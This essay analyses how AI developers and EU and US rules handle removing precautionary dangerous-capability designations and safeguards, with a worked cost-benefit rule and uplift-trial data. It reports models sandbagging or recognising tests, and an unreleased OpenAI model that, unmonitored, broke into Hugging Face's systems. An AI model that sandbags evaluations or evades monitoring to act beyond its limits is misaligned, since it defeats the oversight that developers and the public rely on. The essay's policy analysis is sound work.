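The main obstacle to lowering safeguards is Anthropic's commitment to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for known chemical and biological weapons. The commitment appears in the row of Anthropic's table that replaced CBRN-3. Anthropic may change the details, but it says it will keep "equally or more robust measures over time".

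This leaves room to withdraw a designation, because the row covers only AI systems that have the dangerous ability. If Anthropic concluded that a particular model lacked it, the promise presumably wouldn't cover that model, just as it hasn't required ASL-3 protections for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic hasn't described how it would reach that conclusion about a model it had already designated.

Anthropic has much less room to relax the safeguards on a model that keeps its designation, and how much it has depends on the baseline. The same row calls for classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's "initial Constitutional Classifiers", the kind it launched with Opus 4. If those classifiers are the minimum, Anthropic could undo any improvements it has made since May 2025. The phrase "equally or more robust measures over time" more naturally means that each set of protections must at least match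 the one before it, so every improvement raises the minimum. Neither phrase specifies how many topics a classifier has to cover, so one that blocked fewer topics but resisted jailbreaks equally well on those might satisfy both.

A footnote makes it less clear how binding the promise is. The promise appears in a table column headed as the company's own plan, and the footnote explains that this column only summarises commitments from elsewhere in the policy and related documents. The closest commitment in the body of the policy is weaker. There Anthropic undertakes to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes, and to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Under that wording, it could remove a safeguard if it reported the removal and had tried to keep the risk down. GovAI treated the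 promise as a real commitment in its analysis of the policy, and Anthropic probably does too, but Anthropic could use the wording to argue that it isn't one.

If a removal happens just after one Risk Report, the public might not learn of it until the next, up to six months later. The delay could be slightly longer because each report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication.

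Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decisions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's reasons for going ahead depend heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose. This extra approval isn't required if Anthropic argues that a model is less capable than it thought, although it could remove just as many safeguards on that basis.

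The trust can ask for an external review of all or part of a report, and it must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Such a review would be a good way to check a downgrade, but the trust has to ask for it, and it may stay private. Anthropic is required to commission a public review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the company has withheld information that outside researchers would need.

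A company can also add precautions without making a designation, as Anthropic did in February 2026, while version 2.2 was still in force. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated AI research, which is the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the assessments had become more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

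Such an arrangement would be easier to end than a designation, because Anthropic would only have to change a promise about reports, not declare any model safe. This is also its weakness, because the company could end the arrangement without producing any evidence.

### OpenAI's 2025 framework

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI assesses any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". A Safeguards Report describes a deployment's protections and how well they work. OpenAI's examples of deployments it assesses include every frontier model it plans to release to the public and any AI agent that substantially extends what AI agents can do. Releasing an existing model's weights can also require a new assessment.

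If OpenAI has designated a model as "High" and has already described safeguards that address the risk, the condition about existing reports leaves it little reason to test the model's abilities again. The examples don't include evidence that the designation was mistaken.

The assessment starts with automated tests that stand in for the dangerous ability. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend safeguards, or find that it hasn't. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluations.

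OpenAI's framework describes a finding that a model hasn't crossed a capability threshold only for models whose automated scores stayed below the indicative thresholds. It doesn't explain what happens if a model scores above one and a deep dive then shows it is weaker than its score suggested. The Safety Advisory Group could presumably still clear the model, since it is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

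OpenAI's framework has no counterpart to Anthropic's old rule for cases where the company can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. The closest passage commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. OpenAI still made its precautionary designations of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex while this framework was in force. The framework doesn't describe such designations and so, unsurprisingly, has no written way to end one.

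OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is sensible when the company is deciding whether to add safeguards, but it also means that a low score on a retest could not on its own justify removing them.

The footnote ordinarily exempts models distilled from a model below "High" from extra safety measures. It also covers models that OpenAI has fine-tuned or quantised (stored with less precise weights so that they need less computing power). No rule covers fine-tuned or quantised versions of a designated model either, so OpenAI has to decide case by case.

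OpenAI has a separate trigger for reviewing safeguards: if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, it will check the information and review whether they are sufficient. Evidence that a safeguard is stronger than necessary doesn't trigger a review, although the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can. OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and the level of effectiveness it must reach. A safeguard that far exceeded this level would be an obvious one to relax, but the company has no procedure for proposing that.

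*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, praises the framework's structure but objects that its sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so it "isn't much of a commitment". This objection is especially strong when OpenAI reduces safeguards. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but also decides what is sufficient, so outsiders would struggle to show that weaker safeguards fell short.

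OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without the group's participation. The board may reverse a decision, which could either end a designation or restore one. OpenAI also has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly. A fast track for removing safeguards would be hard to justify, since a few weeks of unnecessary filtering do far less damage than a few weeks without necessary protection.

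OpenAI publishes its test results and reasoning for major deployments, and information about safeguards if a model is above "High". Its framework does not clearly require it to announce a lower designation for a model already in use if there is no new release. However, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it if it lowers its safeguards in response to a competitor.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

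OpenAI may soon replace these clauses. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The company had concluded that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

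OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A mistaken downgrade would also leave a model with less protection than its abilities call for, so the incident is a good argument for requiring strong evidence before lowering a designation.

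Safeguards have also become more expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It uses about 20 per cent more computing power. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as Sol. The more expensive a safeguard is, the more it matters whether a company can find out that a particular model doesn't need it.

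OpenAI meanwhile reassessed Astra under the existing framework. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that OpenAI had gathered more evidence and run additional evaluations since saying that the model might reach the "Critical" level, and that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Because the reassessment confirmed the concern, it doesn't show how OpenAI would have handled the opposite result. It does show that a company can settle a provisional finding in weeks, at least when the evidence is clear enough.

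In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical". It also committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. Astra reached "Critical" before the update appeared, and OpenAI explained the safeguards it required in the announcement about Astra.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten framework yet. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and OpenAI wants this kind of documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

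A later post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. These reviews give the company more chances to correct an earlier judgement before release, but there is no later stage to prompt another review afterwards.

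### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, its early warning tests have an alert threshold meant to flag a model before it reaches one of these levels. An alert calls for a response but isn't a finding that the model is dangerous. This gives Google DeepMind a middle state between "safe" and "designated", which Anthropic lacked when it had to treat Opus 4 as though it had crossed the threshold. Explaining that an alert was false should be easier than retracting a designation.

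For a model that reaches a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, which a company governance body must find adequate before general release. After release, the company can update the safety case to reflect red-teaming results and changes in its view of the threat, and can update the safeguards to keep them adequate. This wording is less one-sided than OpenAI's, because fewer safeguards might still be adequate if the threat had shrunk, but it includes no procedure for reclassifying a model as below a critical level.

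In April 2026, Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. These could help with downgrades, because a company that no longer considered a model critical could keep monitoring it at a tracked level instead of choosing between full safeguards and none.

Other companies have gone no further. In March 2025 the research organisation METR compared the published safety policies of twelve developers and listed their common elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development, the timing of evaluations and ways of updating the policy. The list did not include removing a designation. Meta's 2025 framework did allow a model's risk level to fall through mitigation. Meta would not release a model rated "high" until it had reduced the risk to "moderate". OpenAI abandoned its own version of this method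 in the same year.

### Article 52(5) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes additional duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. A model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on criteria that include the model's size, training compute, benchmark performance and number of users.

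Article 52(5) applies to models that the Commission has designated in this way. The procedure works as follows:

1. At least six months after the decision, the provider may send the Commission a reasoned request for reassessment. It must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation.
2. The Commission must take the request into account, and may then decide to reassess the model under the same criteria. It doesn't have to.
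3. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

Because a request for reassessment must give new reasons, a provider can't simply argue that the Commission was wrong. It would have to take that argument to the EU's General Court, normally within about two months of the decision, long before it could ask for a reassessment. It's less clear whether a new test of an unchanged model counts as a reason that has "arisen since" the decision. It should, because otherwise a provider could never benefit from the research that a precautionary designation is supposed to allow time for.

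Most frontier models can't use this route, because they enter the systemic-risk category by passing the compute threshold and Article 52(5) covers only designations made by the Commission itself. A provider whose model passes the threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category. The Act therefore gives the clearest right to a later review to the smaller group of models that the Commission designates. The Article 52(5) procedure appears to be untested.

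The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so a model can fall out of the definition simply because newer models have overtaken it. The companies' frameworks have no such rule and mostly measure danger against a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's version 2.2 used the online resources of 2023. A model that could help a novice make a weapon in 2025 can still do so in 2030, however many better models exist by then. Each approach fits its purpose, since the EU is deciding which providers to supervise most closely, while the companies are deciding which abilities are safe to release.

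If the Commission granted a request, the provider would therefore be free of the extra duties, but the decision, unlike a withdrawal by Anthropic or OpenAI, wouldn't be a finding that the model was incapable of helping someone make a weapon.

### The Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties on systemic risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused. A signatory must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. Such grounds include new tools for the model, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. A signatory must also review its whole framework at least once a year.

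The code's duty to update applies when the case for accepting a model's risk has weakened, so it doesn't apply when better evaluation methods show that the model is safer than its developer thought. Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models every six months, except for models whose abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed. Developers can therefore skip the update for an unchanged model under a precautionary designation, the kind for which reassessment would be most useful.

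METR (2025) turned the code's requirements into a template framework that developers can adapt. The template has separate parts for updating model reports and for the events that trigger a review of the framework, which helps developers avoid confusing a new finding about one model with a new rule for all models.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May in response to the code and California's law, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess.

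Harmful manipulation overlaps with persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. An outside rule has thus partly reversed OpenAI's decision to redefine its categories. It didn't restore the old thresholds, and a tier in a compliance document may lead to weaker safeguards than OpenAI's framework would have required. But a company bound by the code can't drop a risk from its assessments just by redefining its own categories.

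### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain how they assess dangerous capabilities and what would lead them to update the framework, and they must review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for reviewing the framework and publishing material changes.

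These laws would affect the redefinition of a capability threshold much more than the withdrawal of a designation. A company that raised a threshold would have to publish its reasons, although the laws set no standard for how good those reasons must be. Anthropic already commits to publishing each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which is sooner than the 30 days, and to recording what changed. Some of the justifications in its change logs are short.

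It is also uncertain which document the duty covers. Anthropic addresses requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI has its governance framework. The capability thresholds are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so a change to either might not count as a change to the framework the law covers.

Withdrawing a designation wouldn't change a company's framework, because the company would be applying the same rules to the same model and reaching a different conclusion. California's SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, but withdrawing a designation involves neither. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company couldn't safely keep advertising safeguards it had switched off. If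 it avoided such statements and followed its own published framework, it could apparently end a designation in California without telling the public.

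## Why a designation is harder to remove than to apply

On paper, the same test governs applying and removing a precautionary designation. A developer designates a model while it can't rule out the danger, and ends the designation once it can. If developers nevertheless apply designations easily and remove them rarely or never, the cause must lie in how they gather evidence and make decisions. There are five plausible causes, each with a good objection.

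### What a low score can prove

Solving a hard virology task shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because its testers prompted it badly or gave it the wrong tools. A single round of elicitation therefore gives, in OpenAI's words, "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do.

OpenAI tries to raise that lower bound. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, its testers should also fine-tune the model, because outsiders will be able to. But testers can't try techniques that haven't been invented yet.

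Some models may also do worse in tests than in real use, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. It plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or, failing that, to assume a conservative upper limit on the model's true score. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A low score is therefore a poor reason to lift safeguards if the model can recognise a test.

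*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* contains the best objection. It accepts that tests give a lower bound but says "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". If a developer could never infer a ceiling from low scores, it could never clear any model, and OpenAI clears models regularly. Inferring a ceiling requires an assumption about how much better elicitation could do, whether the model is new or old.

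The objection defeats the claim that lower bounds alone make a designation harder to remove than to apply. A retest can even provide stronger evidence, because elicitation improves over time. If a model still fails a task after a year of better tools and prompting, the failure means more than it did at release. Still, a low score on a new model may agree with everything else its developer knows, while a low score on a designated model contradicts an earlier, worrying result, and somebody has to explain why that result was misleading. Alternatively, the developer could accept the earlier result and use an uplift trial to argue that the skill doesn't give a novice real help.

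### Misuse that never happens

If nobody uses a designated model in an attack for a year, the safeguards may have stopped the attackers, or the model may never have been much use to them. A year without attacks fits both explanations, so it can't help the developer choose between them. OpenAI accepts in a footnote that experience with released models is an important guide to existing risks, but adds that new kinds of severe harm may call for significant safeguards even though such harm has never happened.

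Safeguards hide less than this suggests, however. A developer can still measure the model's capabilities by testing it in-house with the classifiers switched off. The classifiers also provide evidence of what attackers ask for and how far a successful jailbreak gets them.

The hidden evidence would have been weak anyway. Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, which is a very high figure. A developer that thought the model 20 per cent likely to be dangerous would, after one quiet year without safeguards, lower its estimate only to about 19 per cent. Running the model without safeguards to find out would also be reckless. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy, so the first clear sign that the safeguards were necessary would come too late.

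### Retests that nobody has to run

Retesting a model takes up specialists who could be working on the next one, and developers have not committed to paying for tests that might show an older model is less dangerous than its designation assumes. Anthropic's May 2025 policy did require it to retest a model while moving it to ASL-3, but the purpose was to confirm that "further safeguards are not necessary", that is, to check whether the model needed safeguards beyond ASL-3.

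Anthropic also promised to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of required safeguards. It might then redefine a threshold, but the promise doesn't require it to reassess the model that prompted the upgrade. Users can't arrange a reassessment themselves, because the most informative tests need a version of the model without its safeguards, which normally only the developer can provide.

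One objection is that safeguards also cost money, so developers have their own reason to check whether a model needs them. For example, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), new monitoring uses about 20 per cent more computing power, though the figure varies a good deal between tasks. A company with such costs should be willing to pay for a study that might show the safeguards are unnecessary.

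A developer's willingness to retest a model depends on how much clearing that model would save. OpenAI expects most new deployments to need few extra safeguards because it can reuse many existing ones. If it cleared one model, it would still need the classifiers and staff for the others. The incentive to retest is fairly strong for monitoring, because its cost rises with use, and weak for security rules that cover the whole company.

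A developer that does pay for a study may get the result late. Anthropic found that long studies end after stronger models are already out. This delay makes reassuring results lose more of their value than alarming ones. A finding that last year's model was dangerous is still useful because its more capable successor is presumably dangerous too, but a finding that last year's model was safe doesn't show that the successor is below the threshold. This seems the most solid of the five causes, because it would exist even if every developer were rich, honest and indifferent to blame.

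Late evidence of safety still has some uses, because older models can stay in service for a long time and developers keep releasing small, cheap models that may be no more capable than last year's large one. A careful study can also improve the quick tests. If a model that scored 0.8 on a set of virology tasks turned out to give novices little help, the same score would be less worrying next time.

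Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that uncertainty about biological risk gave the company a reason to apply safeguards but made for a weak case that the rest of the industry should act. The same ambiguous results could not justify lifting the company's own safeguards.

### Who gets the blame

Executives have a personal reason to demand more evidence for a downgrade than the facts require. If a company removes safeguards and someone then uses the model in an attack, the public will know which executives approved the change. The harm from keeping unneeded safeguards is spread across thousands of users who each lose a little. A biologist whose question is blocked, for example, rewords it or gives up, and may never learn that the block was unnecessary.

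Anthropic's 2026 policy revision is some evidence that removing a working safeguard attracts more blame than dropping a promise about the future. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in the company's commitments after it dropped its promise to pause development when it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The same revision lowered none of the protections already running. But this is only one revision, and the existing safeguards may simply have been worth keeping.

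Companies can also have incentives to avoid or remove a designation. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, because the declaration would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. A company can also lose customers to a rival if its model needlessly refuses their questions.

A company can add a cheap precaution early and keep it, since removing it gains little and risks a scandal. When a precaution is expensive, the company has more reason to avoid making the designation that would require it. If so, designations are hard to remove mainly when the safeguards are cheap, and the more serious problem with expensive safeguards is that companies adopt them too late.

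### A worked decision rule

Some simple arithmetic helps to show how much these causes matter. Let p be the probability that a model is above the threshold. Let L be the average harm that such a model would cause in a year without safeguards, r the share of that harm that the safeguards prevent, and C the yearly cost of the safeguards, including the cost to users whose legitimate questions they block. A developer should keep the safeguards while

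p × r × L > C

The left-hand side is the expected harm that the safeguards prevent each year, given the developer's uncertainty about the model. The rule assumes that a model below the threshold does no harm of this kind.

Suppose, for illustration, that L is $1,000 million, r is 0.5 and C is $10 million. L would be about that large if a dangerous model had a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a $200 billion disaster, the scale OpenAI means by severe harm. The safeguards then prevent $500 million of expected harm a year if the model is dangerous and none if it isn't, so they are worth keeping while p is above 10 ÷ 500, or 2 per cent.

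Suppose the developer starts at p = 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4 that the model is dangerous. It runs a study whose reassuring result is five times more likely if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. That result divides the odds by five, giving 1 to 20, or about 4.8 per cent. A second, independent study with the same result divides them by five again, giving 1 to 100, or about 1 per cent.

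| Evidence so far | p | Average harm prevented per year | Cost per year | Keep the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| One reassuring study | 4.8% | 24 | 10 | Yes |
| Two independent reassuring studies | 1% | 5 | 10 | No |

The break-even point is the same for adding safeguards as for removing them, so the formula itself does not make a designation harder to remove than to apply. This model needs two studies only because it started at ten times the break-even probability. A model that started at 5 per cent would need only one.

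The second study has to be independent of the first. If it used the same weak prompts, it would repeat the first study's mistakes, and p would stay at about 4.8 per cent. To bring p below 2 per cent, the second result has to be about two and a half times as likely if the model is safe as if it is not, after accounting for everything in the first study.

The decision also depends heavily on L. If L is ten times larger, the break-even point falls to 0.2 per cent and two reassuring studies are not enough. If L is ten times smaller, the break-even point rises to 20 per cent and the developer had no clear reason to designate the model. Nobody has measured L, so two careful people could agree on every test result and still disagree about the downgrade.

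Blame affects the calculation through the cost, C. If the company bears only a fifth of it and its users bear the rest, the company's own break-even point is 0.4 per cent, and it will want a third study before it acts.

The formula can also show when a retest is worth paying for. Suppose each of the two studies gives a reassuring result 75 per cent of the time if the model is safe and 15 per cent of the time if it is dangerous. Both will then be reassuring in about 45 per cent of cases, where removing the safeguards saves $10 million a year and allows about $5 million of harm on average. The two studies together are therefore worth about $2.3 million for each year the model remains in use.

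Studies to check whether a designated model is harmless might cost $3 million. If the company plans to retire the model in a year, its best choice is to skip them and leave the safeguards on, even if the model is 80 per cent likely to be harmless. The studies would be worth running if the model had three years left. A developer can therefore reasonably leave a designation in place without ever finding out whether it was correct.

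### Switching costs and released weights

Removing safeguards also has one-off costs, such as checking the changed system and preparing to restore the protection if the decision proves wrong. The savings from removal have to cover these costs in the time the model has left. If the costs are $8 million and the model has two years left, the break-even point for removal falls from 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent. With one year left, it falls to 0.4 per cent. A model at 1 per cent should therefore lose its safeguards if it has two years left but keep them if it has one.

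Adding safeguards also has one-off costs. If these are $8 million too and the model has two years left, the developer should add safeguards only when p is above 2.8 per cent. Between 1.2 and 2.8 per cent it should leave things as they are, whether or not the model has a designation. Switching costs therefore justify a higher bar for both entry and exit. They make a designation harder to remove than to apply only if adding safeguards costs less than removing them, which may be true of a developer that already runs classifiers on its other models and can easily extend them to one more.

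The break-even point is lower for decisions that can't be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights. Suppose a company expects a decisive study in a year. If it switches a classifier off now and the study finds danger, it can switch the classifier back on after losing one year of protection, so the 2 per cent break-even point still applies. If it publishes the weights and people go on using them for five years, the mistake leads to five years of harm, while waiting for the study would have required only one year of safeguards. Publishing now is worthwhile only if p is below about 0.4 per cent.

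So at 1 per cent, the developer could switch off the classifier but shouldn't publish the weights. The case against relaxing security around the weights is similar but weaker, because a theft would be just as permanent as publication but may never happen.

Five years of harm is probably an overestimate if better open models soon replace the published one. Turning off a classifier is only partly reversible, because anyone who obtains dangerous instructions while it is off will still have them when it comes back on.

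### Precaution as a provisional measure

Regulators dealt with temporary precautions long before AI developers did. The precautionary principle lets authorities act against a possible danger before scientists have established how serious it is. In its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Commission explained how it intended to apply the principle, chiefly to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. It required that someone had identified a potentially dangerous effect and that a scientific evaluation had failed to determine the risk with enough certainty. A precautionary designation fits that description well.

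The Commission regards such measures as provisional, but says authorities should keep them as long as the evidence is incomplete or inconclusive and society considers the risk too high to accept. Research that answered the question or public acceptance of the risk would be a reason to end a measure, but the passing of time alone would not. On this view, Anthropic could consistently call its safeguards for Opus 4 provisional and still keep them for years.

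It would also have had to keep looking for an answer. The Commission drew on Article 5(7) of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which requires a country that acts on insufficient evidence to seek the missing information and review its measure "within a reasonable period of time". The Commission allows time for the scientific work and for reassessing the risk afterwards, but doesn't accept tight budgets or political priorities as excuses for excessive delay.

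That is a stricter standard than the developer in the worked example followed when it skipped a $3 million study. There is a good argument for the stricter standard, because the developer's calculation left out what other developers and regulators would have learned from the study.

The burden of proof also makes a designation harder to remove. *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal website EUR-Lex, explains that consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives have to show that theirs is not. Authorities may require the same of other producers, case by case. A drug company has a strong motive to do the research because it can't sell the drug until it has. An AI developer can sell a designated model from the first day, with the safeguards on. It has taken on the burden of proof but has much less reason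 to meet it, and it also judges whether the proof is good enough.

The Commission's communication is guidance for public authorities and doesn't bind AI companies. The Commission also expected somewhat different principles to apply in areas the trade agreement doesn't cover, such as the environment. But two of its other guidelines are easy to apply to AI designations. Authorities shouldn't aim for zero risk, which rarely exists, and they should consider less restrictive measures that protect people equally well. A developer that can't yet withdraw a designation could still ask whether narrower safeguards would be enough.

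### The case for a strong bias against downgrading

A careful developer might be right to make designations harder to remove than to apply, because a mistaken downgrade could contribute to thousands of deaths, while needless safeguards are a nuisance. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had implemented its ASL-3 safeguards with a reasonable burden on its operations, so keeping them on a harmless model wastes little.

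Evaluations also probably underestimate a model's capabilities more often than they overestimate them. Elicitation improves after release, some models may recognise tests, and OpenAI admitted that it had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. The company that decides on a downgrade also profits from it, and requiring stronger evidence to remove a designation than to apply one would help to correct for that incentive.

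The decision rule already accounts for the size of the harm, so using it again to require stronger evidence for removing a designation counts it twice. If the break-even probability of harm is 2 per cent, a developer following the rule already keeps safeguards on a model that is 95 per cent likely to be harmless.

The other arguments are better because they are reasons to distrust the company's estimate of p. The natural remedy is to give its evidence less weight. If a reassuring study by the company counted for a factor of two instead of five, the company would need four of them to bring p from 20 per cent to below 2. It would then have a reason to pay for independent studies that deserve more weight. A blanket presumption against downgrades wouldn't give it that reason.

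A strong bias against removal can also make developers less cautious at the start. Suppose again that a decisive study will arrive in a year and the model will be in use for five. If the company can drop the safeguards after a reassuring result, adding them now is worthwhile when p is above 2 per cent. If it can never drop them, adding them now means keeping them for all five years, and waiting for the study is better unless p is above about 9 per cent.

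Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for policymakers, who can entrench ineffective measures by acting too early or leave society exposed by waiting for conclusive data. A workable way to reverse a measure reduces the harm of acting too early.

Anthropic evidently didn't reason like this about Opus 4, since it decided to apply the protections before it knew whether the model needed them. But it considered those protections affordable. A developer would have a much stronger reason to put off a designation if it might never be able to remove safeguards as expensive as OpenAI's new monitoring.

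## Evidence that a model is below the threshold

A developer that wants to withdraw a designation has to show that the model can't give the help described in the threshold. For early models, a developer could show this with a failed quiz, but *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's o1-preview did not clearly fail. Its final version scored 81 per cent on multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, compared with about 79 per cent for human experts with access to Google.

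Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that models now clearly beat experts on most public multiple-choice tests relevant to biological risk, though they were mostly behind in early 2023. A model with a precautionary designation has usually done well on such tests already, so its developer needs other evidence that it is below the threshold. The developer can measure what people achieve with the model, show that much stronger attempts to draw out the ability fail, or remove the ability and show that it does not return.

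### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic's 2025 uplift trial for Claude Opus 4 measured planning. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards, with extended thinking and research tools. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps.

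Average scores were 25 per cent for the control group, 42 per cent for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic reported this as an uplift over the control group of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk.

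Opus 4 was therefore inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic still declined to rule out that it had crossed the threshold, which was reasonable with so few participants. Anthropic reported a spread of 13 points either side of each group's average. If the control group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the same plans would have put Opus 4 above 2.8.

A larger repeat could have settled which side of the margin Opus 4 was on, and it would have taken little work, since each participant worked for two days at most. But it would have tested only written plans. Anthropic calls such trials substantially weaker proxies for the real world, because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It still used a similar margin, to be conservative. That choice is conservative if the missing obstacles would stop people who have good plans, but less so if a model is most useful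 after the planning stage, when someone needs to know why an experiment failed.

Few developers could have offered even this much evidence. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on hands-on work comes from a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research group Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and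 OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

Every participant had a four-hour lesson in using AI models, then 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Three of the five tasks formed what the researchers call the core sequence, a harmless model of the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks came with goals but no protocols or teaching, and participants had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

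| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Ratio (95% interval, where given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
| Success on a typical task, later statistical estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

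The first row shows the researchers' preregistered main outcome, on which the models gave no benefit. The last row comes from an analysis they designed after seeing how few people finished. It pools the five tasks to estimate how much a model would help on a similar task. The estimate is compatible with no help, though the researchers put the chance of some benefit at about 85 per cent.

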